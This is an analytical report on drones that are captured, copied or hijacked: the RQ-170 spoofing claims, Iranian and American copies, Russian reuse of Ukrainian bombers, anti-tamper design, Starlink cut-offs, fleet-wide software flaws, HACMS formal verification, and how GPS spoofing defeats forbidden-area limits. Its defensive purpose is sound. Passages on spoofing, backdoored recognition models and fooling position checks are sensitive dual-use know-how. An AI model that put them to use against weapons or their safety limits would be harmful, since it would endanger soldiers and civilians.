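The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gives the most detailed account of how Iran might have captured the drone. According to an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone, Iranian specialists first jammed its communications, which made it switch to autopilot and head for its base in Afghanistan. He said they then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at that base. They had learned how to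 do this partly by taking apart simpler American drones that Iran had captured or shot down earlier, he said.

If this is true, a spoofer could work out the drone's destination, which spoofing requires, because the autopilot was set to fly back to base when it lost contact. The engineer said the landing site was at almost the same altitude as the base, but the difference of a few metres damaged the drone's underside, which was why the banners covered it. A rough landing after a malfunction would explain the banners equally well.

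According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, the engineer also said that the landing site shared either its latitude or its longitude with the base, so the team had to falsify only one coordinate. This is harder to accept, because RQ-170s flew from Kandahar, and Kashmar lies almost four degrees farther north and more than seven degrees farther west. If the drone came from Kandahar, neither coordinate matches.

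American specialists doubted almost every step, and a senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Dennis Gormley, an expert on unmanned aircraft at the University of Pittsburgh, thought Iran's air defences could not have detected the drone, although an aviation website suggested that a Russian-made system might have picked up its radio signals. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a think tank, pointed out that the drone used encrypted GPS signals. Other engineers said it navigated mainly by inertial sensors. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought a hijacking was possible if Russia or China had helped, perhaps by finding a flaw in how the drone's designers had applied the encryption.

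Most experts thought the drone had probably failed and glided down, but American officials could not explain how it had reached the ground intact. Both explanations may also be partly right, since jamming alone might have cut the operators off from the drone, which then came down by itself. The evidence that Iran chose the landing place consists of claims by one anonymous engineer and by Iranian officials, who had an obvious reason to boast.

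The engineer said the Revolutionary Guards knew that the drone might be rigged to destroy itself but were too excited to keep away. It did not explode. In 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's memory, including a landing at Kandahar. If the video is genuine, any protection on that part of the memory had failed.

The Sentinel carried no weapons, so even a hijacker with full control could not have used it to fire on American troops. David Aitel, who ran a company that developed offensive cyber software, said at the time that the nightmare was someone taking over an armed drone and using it against friendly troops or an embassy. He considered a drone that merely landed bad but "not as bad as it could be".

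### The Iranian drones modelled on it

In May 2014, Iran displayed a copy of the RQ-170 beside the original. People familiar with the aircraft said the copy was a mock-up that could not fly, but Iran announced a successful test flight that November. The Aviationist (2026) describes a family of drones in three sizes: the Shahed 161, at 40 per cent of the original's scale, the Shahed 191 Saeqeh, at 60 per cent, and the full-size Shahed 171 Simorgh. The Revolutionary Guards presented the Saeqeh in 2016 as an attack drone that could carry four precision-guided bombs. No anti-tamper measure inside the original could have prevented Iran from copying the spy aircraft's shape to make a weapon.

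On 10 February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. Israeli officials called it a copy of the RQ-170, and experts who studied the wreckage thought its shape strongly resembled the Saeqeh's, but The Washington Post (2018) reported that the military's spokesman could not confirm the model. Two months later, according to Defense News (2018), the Israeli military announced that the drone had been carrying explosives to attack a target in Israel, but did not name the target. If Israel's account is correct, a weapon modelled on a captured American drone came close to striking an American ally just over six years after the capture.

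Iran also says it has used Saeqehs against the Islamic State in Syria. In April 2026, during the American war with Iran, U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) released a video of a strike on a drone of this shape on the ground. The Aviationist says the drone may have been a decoy, because a missile launcher hit in the same video burned without the secondary explosions that its fuel and warheads should have caused.

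### America's copy of the Shahed

The clearest case of an attack with a copied weapon involves LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. According to 1News (2026), the United States made covert efforts to obtain Shahed-136s and first built replicas so that its forces could practise shooting them down. Developers then adapted the replicas into LUCAS.

CENTCOM announced on 28 February 2026 that it had used LUCAS drones against Iran. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed the drones, which cost about $35,000 each according to Ma's *U.S. military gives Iran a taste of its own medicine* (2026). In The EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2026), CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, describes how the US copied an Iranian drone: "We captured it, pulled the guts out" and sent it to America. Before the war, an Iranian military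 spokesman had called the copying an honour, according to Sandboxx. Both governments thus acknowledge the drone's origin, which is rare in this field. By mid-March the Pentagon was planning mass production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reports that by 2 March a video showed a LUCAS, itself a copy, lying in the Iraqi desert, apparently almost undamaged and so available for others to copy. In November Ali Balali, an adviser to the Revolutionary Guards, said Iran was reverse-engineering American weapons it had captured in 2025 and 2026. This is an Iranian claim carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026), and it doesn't establish that any copy works.

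Iran has also captured an American underwater drone made by Anduril. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* reports that the U.S. Navy described the vehicle as defective and unclassified. If so, the Navy had the simplest protection available, which is to leave secrets out of machines it expects to lose.

### Captured drones flown back in Ukraine

The largest claim of reuse concerns the Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian drone with six rotors that drops bombs and usually operates 5 to 10 kilometres from its pilot. A Russian technician with the call sign "Voron" said in an interview that specialists had restored more than 170 of them since January 2025 and supplied them to several units, according to *Что вообще происходит* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. Voron also described an intercepted radio conversation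 in which Ukrainian soldiers could not understand why their own Vampire was dropping anti-tank mines on them.

The number, the success of the attacks and the radio conversation are all claims from the Russian side alone. Lenta.ru's *Украинские дроны «Баба Яга» перепрошили и выпустили против ВСУ* (2026) reports that Russian technicians also load new firmware into captured "Baba Yaga" drones. But its source is a Russian war correspondent, and it may describe some of the same aircraft, since "Baba Yaga" is a Russian nickname for heavy bombers such as the Vampire. The claim is still believable, because 170 drones over a year and a half is nine or ten a month, and a heavy bomber that can fly many missions is worth more repair work than a small drone that flies once.

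This is the simplest form of redirection, and it doesn't require hacking a drone in flight. But the Vampire needs a pilot, so the Russians had to supply their own pilots as well as repair the drones. With an autonomous weapon, they might only need to change the list of targets. The soldiers' reported confusion suggests that a captured drone also has an advantage over a Russian-made bomber, because troops may hesitate to shoot at a drone that looks and sounds like their own.

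Ukraine thinks Russia may also be reusing Ukrainian long-range drones. 24 Канал's *Росія може використовувати захоплені українські дрони для провокацій у Європі* (2026) describes footage, filmed by a Ukrainian interceptor, of a drone that closely resembled the Ukrainian FP-1 and FP-2. It could have been a repaired original or a Russian copy, and it is impossible to tell which from the footage. Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, said he knew for certain that Russia was collecting surviving drones, repairing them and preparing them for "provocations".

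Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, warned on 20 July 2026 that Russia might attack a NATO country with a Ukrainian drone and let Ukraine take the blame, according to WP Wiadomości's *Szef MON ostrzega. Rosja może użyć ukraińskich dronów do prowokacji* (2026). He listed the Baltic states, Finland, Romania and Poland as possible targets in remarks quoted in Moldova Suverană's *POLONIA AVERTIZEAZĂ CĂ RUSIA AR PUTEA FOLOSI DRONE UCRAINENE CAPTURATE*. Such an attack would hurt Ukraine, the drone's producer, by hitting its supporters, and investigators would correctly identify the wreckage as Ukrainian.

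No one has publicly proved that this has happened. On 8 June a drone exploded near the village of Lopatna in Moldova during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Residents saw Ukrainian writing on the debris, and Moldova's foreign ministry said the drone was very probably Ukrainian, but Ukraine's foreign minister said it was Russian. A navigation failure, jamming and a repaired drone all remain possible. Serial numbers could help Ukraine, as with the stray drones in the Baltic states, but Ukraine would have to persuade other governments that it had not falsified its launch records.

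### Drones loaded with malware

Ukraine may have begun loading its drones with malware to hinder anyone who reuses them. Reports describe malware that damages the USB port of the drone or of a computer connected to it, blocks attempts to load new firmware, or reveals the new operator's location. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* adds that the malware can let someone hijack the drone remotely.

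The evidence is thin. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* traces the story to a video on social media and a Reddit post. dev.ua quotes the Telegram channel of a Russian training project for drone operators, which said its operators had found several infected drones at the front. The claim comes from the side the software harmed, which had no obvious reason to advertise a Ukrainian success. But an electrical fault could also damage a single port, and a rumour of malware might deter some technicians even if few drones carried any.

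A burned-out port does the enemy little harm, because a workshop can replace a captured drone's electronics. Revealing the operator's position could do much more harm, since artillery or another drone can then attack the people who launched the captured one. Letting Ukraine take control of a reused drone would be the most valuable function and also the riskiest, because it is a backdoor in Ukraine's own weapons. If Russian technicians found out how to trigger it, they might be able to take over drones that Ukraine was still flying.

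### How anti-tamper measures work

Designers usually begin by encrypting the weapon's software, maps and target list. The encrypted data sits in an ordinary memory chip, and a protected chip holds the key. When the weapon starts up, the protected chip checks the software's signature and then unlocks the software. Someone who removes the memory chip and reads it elsewhere gets only scrambled data. The investigators at Zaporizhzhia could read what the Russian drone was looking for because its makers had not encrypted its stored data.

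The next measure is to erase the key when something goes wrong. Overwriting the many gigabytes a weapon may store takes a while, but erasing a 256-bit key takes a tiny fraction of a second and makes everything it protected unreadable. The designer can also keep the key in memory that needs constant power, so that it is lost when the battery dies, but a loose connector could then erase the key of a working weapon in flight.

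The weapon has to detect tampering so that it can erase the key. Sensors in the casing can respond to light, a lifted cover or a break in a fine mesh of wires around the electronics. They need their own small battery, or an enemy could open the weapon without setting them off once the main battery was flat. Maintenance crews also need an authorised way to open the weapon, and an enemy may try to steal the means of doing so.

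A weapon can go further and destroy itself, either with a small charge that destroys the computer or by setting off its main warhead if it comes down without hitting a target. Setting off the warhead leaves less to study but may kill civilians or the soldiers who come to recover the weapon. A timer or a crash sensor can trigger either one without an order, which matters when the weapon has no radio link.

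Each measure has limits, and they depend on the weapon and on who is examining it:

| Measure | Cheap weapon | Weapon that crashes unexploded | Weapon in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Encryption costs little, but a cheap computer may have no protected place for the key | Unscrambled data may stay in working memory until the battery dies | Specialists may work out the key from the chip's circuits or its electrical behaviour |
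| Key erasure | Costs little if the key sits in memory that needs power | The impact may break the circuit that should erase the key | Does not help if other weapons share a key that the enemy already has |
| Casing sensors | Add weight, testing and a second battery | The impact may disable them before anyone opens the casing | Specialists with several specimens can learn where the sensors are |
| Self-destruction | Adds an explosive and makes the weapon more dangerous to handle | The fault that stopped the warhead may stop this charge as well | Comes too late once the enemy has made the weapon safe, and fragments still reveal parts and materials |

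The producer of a cheap weapon used in large numbers should assume that the enemy will recover one intact and study it. If self-destruction works 95 per cent of the time and each failure is independent, the enemy has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one intact specimen after 45 crashes. At 99 per cent reliability, the same chance takes about 230 crashes, which an army that launches hundreds of drones a night could reach quickly. The producer should therefore give each drone its own key, valid for a single mission, so that a laboratory that needs three months to extract the key could not use it against other drones.

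Even good cryptographic keys don't stop an enemy from reusing or copying a captured airframe. A technician who cannot read the computer can connect the motors to a different one, and an engineer can measure the shape of a wing. For a weapon like the Vampire, anti-tamper measures can protect the rest of the fleet and make reuse more expensive, but only physically destroying the machine reliably prevents the enemy from using it.

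### Cutting off Russian Starlink terminals

A supplier can stop an enemy from using a product that has fallen into its hands if the product depends on a service the supplier still controls. SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but by 2024 Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that intermediaries had imported through other countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At the end of 2025, the troops began attaching the terminals to strike drones. The Insider describes videos of such drones hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front, and says an attack on a passenger train became the formal reason for Ukraine's campaign against them.

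SpaceX could not switch off Starlink over Ukraine without also cutting off Ukrainian forces, who depended on it (The Washington Times, 2026). The first restriction, in place by 31 January 2026, blocked the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. It applied to fast Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones, and it did not affect terminals in Russian trenches. On 1 February Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in a post quoted by TechSpot that the steps against unauthorised use seemed to have worked. The next day Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "whitelist" of approved terminals. SpaceX would disconnect all the others. Fedorov said in UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* that the Russian terminals were blocked.

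Ukrainian sources differ on how much the restriction reduced Russian attacks. UNN also quotes Beskrestnov as saying that Russian assaults had halted, while a source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Both had reason to present the measure as a success, but Russian military bloggers complained about it too, as The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* reports. It is therefore fairly certain that the restriction disrupted Russian communications, but less clear how much it slowed the fighting.

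For drones, the benefit was large but temporary, because Russia switched to its own relay networks. The relays are harder to set up than a $400 terminal and do not cover the whole country, so Russia's drones still lost range and became less convenient to use. But Russia controls the relays, so no American company can switch them off.

B2B News' *Russian forces lose Starlink access* (2026) reports that the restriction also affected civilians, who had to register their terminals again through the defence ministry's list. Anyone in Ukraine who missed the announcement or could not complete the registration risked losing what might be the only connection in a damaged town. Ukraine accepted that risk. The restriction also showed how much Ukraine's own forces depend on a foreign company's decisions.

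The method worked because a Starlink terminal needs SpaceX's satellites and has to identify itself to the network. A captured Vampire never has to contact its maker, so Ukraine has no equivalent list to remove it from. Even with Starlink, approval applies to the terminal rather than the person using it, so an approved terminal captured by Russian soldiers may keep working until its owner reports the loss.

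## How one flaw can affect a whole fleet, and why it may go unnoticed

A captured Vampire gives the enemy one bomber, but a flaw in software shared by a whole fleet could give it hundreds of weapons, because an attack that works against one copy will probably work against the rest. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warned that this could lead to "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. The paper, for the think tank Center for a New American Security, compares autonomous weapons with ones that wait for a person to approve each target.

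### How much harm a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre judges a weapon by how much damage it could do from when it starts to go wrong until a person can correct it. The damage depends on the size of its warhead, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. An army should then add up the damage for all weapons of that type in use at the time, since they probably share the fault.

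A simple formula covers most of this:

*H* = *N* × *r* × *t*

*H* is the total number of wrong strikes, *N* is the number of weapons affected, *r* is how many wrong strikes each one makes per hour, and *t* is the number of hours until someone stops them. If each weapon carries *m* missiles, *H* can't exceed *N* × *m*.

Suppose an enemy corrupts 20 drones that each carry four missiles and can attack twice an hour. If operators are supervising the drones and can stop them all within six minutes (0.1 hours), the drones make 20 × 2 × 0.1 = 4 wrong strikes. Now suppose the drones have no link to their operators and stay up for eight hours. At the same rate, they would make 20 × 2 × 8 = 320 wrong strikes, but they carry only 80 missiles, so they make 80 and run out after two hours.

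A flaw is more dangerous in a weapon that searches for longer, even if the weapon can strike only once. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar transmitters. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. If both had the same fault in their target recognition, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across a friendly or civilian radar.

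The formula also helps assess whether to remove the link to keep hackers out. In the example, the drones without a link do 20 times as much harm, so removing the link would reduce the average harm only if it made a takeover more than 20 times less likely. Scharre thought keeping the link would usually be safer, because malware can still get in during maintenance, for example from a USB stick. The factor of 20 would be smaller if the hijacker could jam the link and stop the operators from stepping in.

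### Separate flaws and a common flaw

Suppose an army has 100 weapons and an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of compromising each one. If every weapon has a separate flaw, the chance that the enemy compromises at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If all 100 have the same flaw, the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of finding it and compromising all of them, and otherwise compromises none.

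| | Separate flaws | One common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one weapon | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of losing five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average number lost | 1 | 1 |

The average is the same, but the consequences are very different. Air defences around a base can probably deal with one rogue drone, or even five, but 100 arriving together might overwhelm them. A shared flaw is also more valuable to the enemy, who will put more effort into finding it, so 1 per cent may be too low an estimate for it.

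A shared software flaw has already disabled a group of military aircraft. Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific and all their onboard computers shut down. Testers had not checked how the software would handle the date line. No enemy was involved, but an enemy who knew about such a fault could have planned to exploit it.

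Fleets of identical drones could soon be much larger. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition. Buying from several companies provides some variety, though less if they use the same flight software or radios.

### The limits of varied software

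A producer can reduce the risk of losing its whole fleet by using several versions of the software. If four versions each run on 25 weapons, and each version has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of losing at least one group rises to 3.9 per cent. But the chance of losing all 100 weapons falls to one in 100 million.

Variety also has drawbacks. Vignard points out that systems from different suppliers may interact in unforeseen ways, and that testing them together is difficult, slow and expensive. Uniform standards make it easier for weapons to work together. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) urges governments to use their contracts to make critical software more varied, but accepts that several versions may cost more to maintain and support.

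Adding a weak version of the software can make a fleet less secure. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found in simulations that variety does not necessarily protect a network, because much depends on how vulnerable each version is. Suppose a producer replaces the software on half of the 100 weapons with a version that has a 5 per cent chance of compromise. The chance of losing all 100 falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but the average number lost rises from one to three.

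Separately written programs also tend to contain the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models write programs in three programming languages, then ran a million random test cases on the 48 programs that passed an initial check. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

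Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the model or the language often did not prevent the mistake.

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, with the majority deciding the output. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, so voting helps against accidental errors. But an attacker would choose an input that causes a failure instead of waiting for one, so the share of programs that fail on any input matters more. Voting reduced that share much less, with about 44 per cent of single programs and 32 per cent of groups failing on at least one test case. These percentages are only a rough guide to security,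 because the failures were ordinary mistakes that an attacker might not be able to exploit.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of a similar problem when the same AI model writes, defends and tests software. The model may introduce a flaw, fail to notice it and then fail to test for it. The paper cites research on many pairs of models, which found that more capable models make more similar errors. A producer who uses AI to write four versions of a weapon's software may therefore get much less variety than expected.

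Feldman and colleagues propose giving operators several recognition models with different designs or training data, so that they can switch if an enemy learns to fool one. This would not protect against a backdoor if all the models were trained on the same poisoned images. Training each model on a separate share of the images would help, but in RAND's experiment, models that were each trained on a third of the data were less robust to attacks. A sensible compromise is probably to vary the recognition models where there is enough data, but keep the message formats uniform so that the weapons can work together.

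### How a breach stays hidden

Vignard expects flaws to go unnoticed for longer in autonomous weapons than in other weapons, because the operators are farther away from the weapons and less involved in running them. If a weapon is out of contact, its operators can't easily tell whether it is working properly. They may not learn that it has attacked the wrong target until survivors report the attack.

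Operators may not see what is happening even when they have a link to the weapon. The supervised autonomous weapons that Scharre described in 2016 were on ships, bases and vehicles, where people were present and could physically disable them. Someone supervising a distant drone has to rely on software, which an intruder may control. In one of the security tests that GAO reviewed, the testers took over the operators' terminals, watched the operators' screens and manipulated the system. In several other tests, logs recorded the intrusion but the operators did not read them.

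Long deployments also help the enemy, because a flaw can survive for years. Vignard cites Heartbleed, a bug that went undiscovered in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years. According to a 2016 estimate, such a flaw lasts ten months on average before someone finds and fixes it. A producer that delivers 5,000 drones a month could deliver 50,000 with the flaw in that time. The delay may be shorter now that AI can search code for flaws.

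After a flaw is found, the danger continues until the weapons are fixed. Officials from one American weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that testing a fix fully could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular places. In the meantime, commanders have to choose between using weapons with a known flaw and doing without them.

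A breach is harder to recognise in a weapon that uses a trained model, because the model's decisions are hard to trace even when engineers have the weapon in front of them. Operators who are used to odd but successful decisions may see nothing suspicious in another odd one. They may also trust the machine too much. In 2003, the Patriot crew accepted the computer's mistaken identification and shot down the British Tornado. According to Scharre, an Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

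### Groups of drones that share data

Drones that work as a group can share what they detect. If one reports an enemy tank, the others can attack it without having detected it themselves. An enemy who corrupts a single drone may therefore misdirect the whole group, even if the other drones run different software. The false report comes from a genuine member of the group, so it passes any check on who sent it.

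A group of drones may also share data while out of contact with its operators, who then can't see a false report spreading. The longer the drones stay out of contact, the more attacks they can base on that report. Afterwards, investigators have to work out which drone first reported the target, and that drone may have destroyed itself in the attack.

Strange behaviour in a group can also have innocent causes. Feldman and colleagues warn that a swarm that loses its communications or some of its drones may become disoriented, and that its members might attack each other or targets nobody designated. Operators who see this under heavy jamming could easily blame the jamming and miss a sabotaged drone.

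Drones in a group can reduce errors by checking each other's findings. Suppose each drone wrongly identifies a truck as a tank 5 per cent of the time. If two out of three drones must agree before an attack, and their errors are independent, the error rate falls to about 0.7 per cent. But if an enemy has planted the same backdoor in all three, they will all make the same mistake and the vote provides no protection.

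Feldman and colleagues suggest that if software monitoring the drones' models detects the same anomaly in a large share of them, it should order the whole group to stop fighting. An enemy who learned to cause the anomaly could then stop the group at will, but for the producer that is much better than having the drones attack its own soldiers.

### Withdrawing a whole class of weapons

Vignard, like Feldman and colleagues, expects that an army whose weapons turned on it would withdraw every weapon of that type while investigators looked for the cause. An enemy who redirected one drone could therefore deny the army thousands of others, possibly in the middle of a battle. If the weapons ran several versions of the software, the army might be able to ground only those with the affected version, provided it could quickly establish that the other versions did not have the same flaw.

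Armed forces already ground whole fleets after accidents. In December 2023 the American military grounded all its Ospreys, a type of crewed aircraft, a week after one crashed off Japan and killed eight people, as Copp (2023) reported in *US military grounds entire fleet of Osprey aircraft*. If an autonomous weapon struck its own side, investigators would also have to consider whether an enemy had caused the strike and was waiting to cause another.

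They could not assume that an enemy was responsible, because weapons used on a large scale make mistakes without any interference. Scharre notes that even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be safe, because the Patriots had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that rate, a million opportunities would produce about 100 wrong attacks. One wrong attack is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and an enemy could claim to have caused an accident, hoping to get the weapons withdrawn.

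Restricting the weapons without withdrawing them is also risky. After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby. Nine days later, one battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic mode and fired immediately. A Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. When Scharre wrote about the incident 13 years later, Army investigators still did not know why the missile had hit that aircraft. They had the crew's testimony and no reason to suspect sabotage. An investigation could take even longer if an enemy were trying to hide the evidence.

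### Retaliating against the wrong party

Political leaders may want to respond within hours, long before investigators know what happened. If they mistake a malfunction for an attack, they may strike a country that did nothing. They may also blame the wrong country for a real attack, especially if the attacker has left false clues. Poland has warned of a simple version of this, in which Russia might use captured Ukrainian drones against a NATO country.

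In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it made no sense for the Americans to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Scharre points out that the Soviets could have asked the Americans over a hotline but might not have believed the answer, since the Americans would also have denied a real attack. A country accused of hijacking a weapon would have the same difficulty proving its innocence.

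Good records do not always show what caused a failure. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Regulators concluded that year that one unusually fast automated sale had set off the crash. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with market manipulation, and an official at another regulator said he was at least partly responsible for the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined. If American authorities could still disagree about the cause of a stock market crash five years later, a government should not expect to find out within a few days who hijacked a weapon.

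### Soldiers can be deceived too

People also attack their own side by mistake, and enemies can deceive or bribe them. In January 2024 a drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). People were also operating the Patriots in both 2003 shootdowns, so keeping a person in charge of a weapon does not prevent every mistake.

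Scharre accepts this, but argues that people differ enough that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. In Iraq, the crews could also regain control after each shootdown, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

The argument is strong but incomplete, because soldiers share training, orders and habits. The Army criticized the Patriot crews' culture, which suggests that many crews might have accepted the same wrong identification. Crewed weapons can also share software flaws, as the F-22s did. Human and machine errors therefore differ in degree, though the difference may be very large.

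To bribe 100 crews, an enemy has to approach at least 100 people, and any of them might report it. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But an enemy who plants a backdoor in the software of 100 identical weapons may need to bribe only one person.

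## Design limits on what a hijacked weapon can do

If bribing one person can be enough to plant a backdoor in 100 weapons, a producer can't count on keeping every intruder out. Engineers can also design a weapon as if an intruder has already got in. They can keep a corrupted component away from the flight controls and the warhead, restrict where and when the weapon can attack, and give its owners a way to stop it.

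### DARPA's attempt to seal off intruders

In many drones, an intruder who breaks into one program can reach all the others. For example, if the camera and steering software run on the same computer, a flaw in the operating system can let an intruder get from the camera software to the steering software.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ended in 2017, tried to prevent this using formal methods. Engineers describe mathematically what a program must do, then prove that the code does it, and a computer checks the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

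In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe their work on a small quadcopter built from commercial parts and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost 10 metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. Before the researchers changed anything, a team of professional hackers attacked both aircraft. The hackers took over the quadcopter in several ways, including through its unencrypted radio link, and broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory problems in other companies' components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber-attack.

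Each aircraft had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communicating with the ground and running the camera. The researchers installed seL4 on the mission computer. seL4 is a very small operating-system core that controls which programs can exchange data, and its developers had proved that it enforces those controls. The camera software, which nobody had proved correct, ran in a sealed section, or partition. The researchers also rewrote much of the other software, including about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code.

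The hackers then attacked again, with access to the source code and all the design documents. They had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter from outside, and failed. DARPA then let them start from inside the camera partition. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they could run their own code there with root access, or full control of that partition. They could not get out of it or disrupt the aircraft. They failed again with the helicopter in the air, and the two test pilots on board noticed no difference in how it flew.

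The helicopter's rebuilt software stopped two attacks that Cofer and colleagues staged in flight, both of which resemble tampering by a supplier or a maintenance worker. The first used a corrupted device in the helicopter's USB socket to try to spread a virus from the data-logging software and disable the camera. The second, which is the most relevant to redirection, used hostile code in the camera software to try to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated forbidden airspace.

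DARPA later invited hackers at the DEF CON security convention to attack the quadcopter, and none succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. This adds little to the earlier result, since the professionals in that test had more time and inside knowledge.

### What separation leaves open

The hackers' final report said the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack", which is narrower than saying nobody can hack them. The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system without such proofs and relied on the mission computer for protection. The proofs also don't guard against an altered chip.

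Cofer and colleagues chose at the start not to address two dangers. An enemy can always jam the radio, and an enemy who steals an authorised user's identity can give any order the user could. The researchers thought it would be wrong to restrict in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone, even if the user wants to crash it.

The researchers could seal off the helicopter's camera because the aircraft didn't need it to fly, but an autonomous weapon needs its camera and recognition model to choose what to attack. Engineers therefore have to leave a connection between the model and the weapon controls, though they can limit what passes through it. The model might send only a target's label and location, and a small, proven program could check whether an attack there is allowed before arming the warhead. A model with a backdoor could still choose the wrong truck within the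 permitted area, but it could not change the area.

This protection could suit cheap weapons, because copying software costs almost nothing. If the proofs and rewriting cost a hypothetical $10 million, a fleet of 100,000 drones would bear $100 each. But every drone would also need a computer that can run the separated software, and engineers would have to check each later change.

### Who can change the limits

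A producer can program a weapon to attack only in certain places, for a certain time or after receiving a code. These limits address the problem that the HACMS researchers left open, because they restrict even a hijacker with a stolen key, though they restrict the real operator as well.

How well these limits work depends on who can change them after launch. If an operator can enlarge the permitted area by radio, so can a hijacker with the same key, but if nobody can, the weapon may be useless when the front line moves. A sensible compromise is to let radio orders tighten a limit but never loosen it. An operator could shrink the area or bring forward the expiry time in flight, but could loosen either limit only by connecting a cable before launch. A hijacker with the radio key could then stop the weapon from attacking, but could not send it to attack outside the permitted area.

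### Why a forbidden area fails under spoofing

Confining a weapon to a permitted area is usually safer than giving it a list of forbidden ones. The list has to include every place the producer wants to protect, and it may leave out a unit that moved that morning. A weapon confined to a permitted area doesn't attack places the planners forgot. Friendly troops can still advance into the area, so the permission should also expire.

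Both kinds of limit depend on the weapon's estimate of its own position. Let *F* be the forbidden area, *x* the weapon's true position and *b* the error a spoofer has added. The software should block an attack whenever *x* is in *F*, but it can check only the reported position, *x* + *b*. The ban therefore fails when

*x* is in *F*, but *x* + *b* is not

Suppose a weapon is 10 kilometres inside its producer's territory, which it is programmed never to attack. A spoofer shifts its reported position 30 kilometres towards the enemy. The software then calculates that the weapon is 20 kilometres inside enemy territory and permits an attack. A shift in the opposite direction would only deny the producer use of the weapon, by making it hold fire over a genuine target.

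Ukraine and the Baltic countries both say that the drones that strayed into the Baltic region were not supposed to cross NATO airspace, DW reports. A ban on attacks in Estonia would have worked only if the drones' software had calculated that they were in Estonia. If jamming had left them with no position rather than a false one, a rule against arming without a reliable position could have helped.

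A producer can add a safety margin around the forbidden area. If the weapon's other sensors would miss an error that grows at speed *v*, then after a flight of time *t* the margin must be at least

*m* = *vt*

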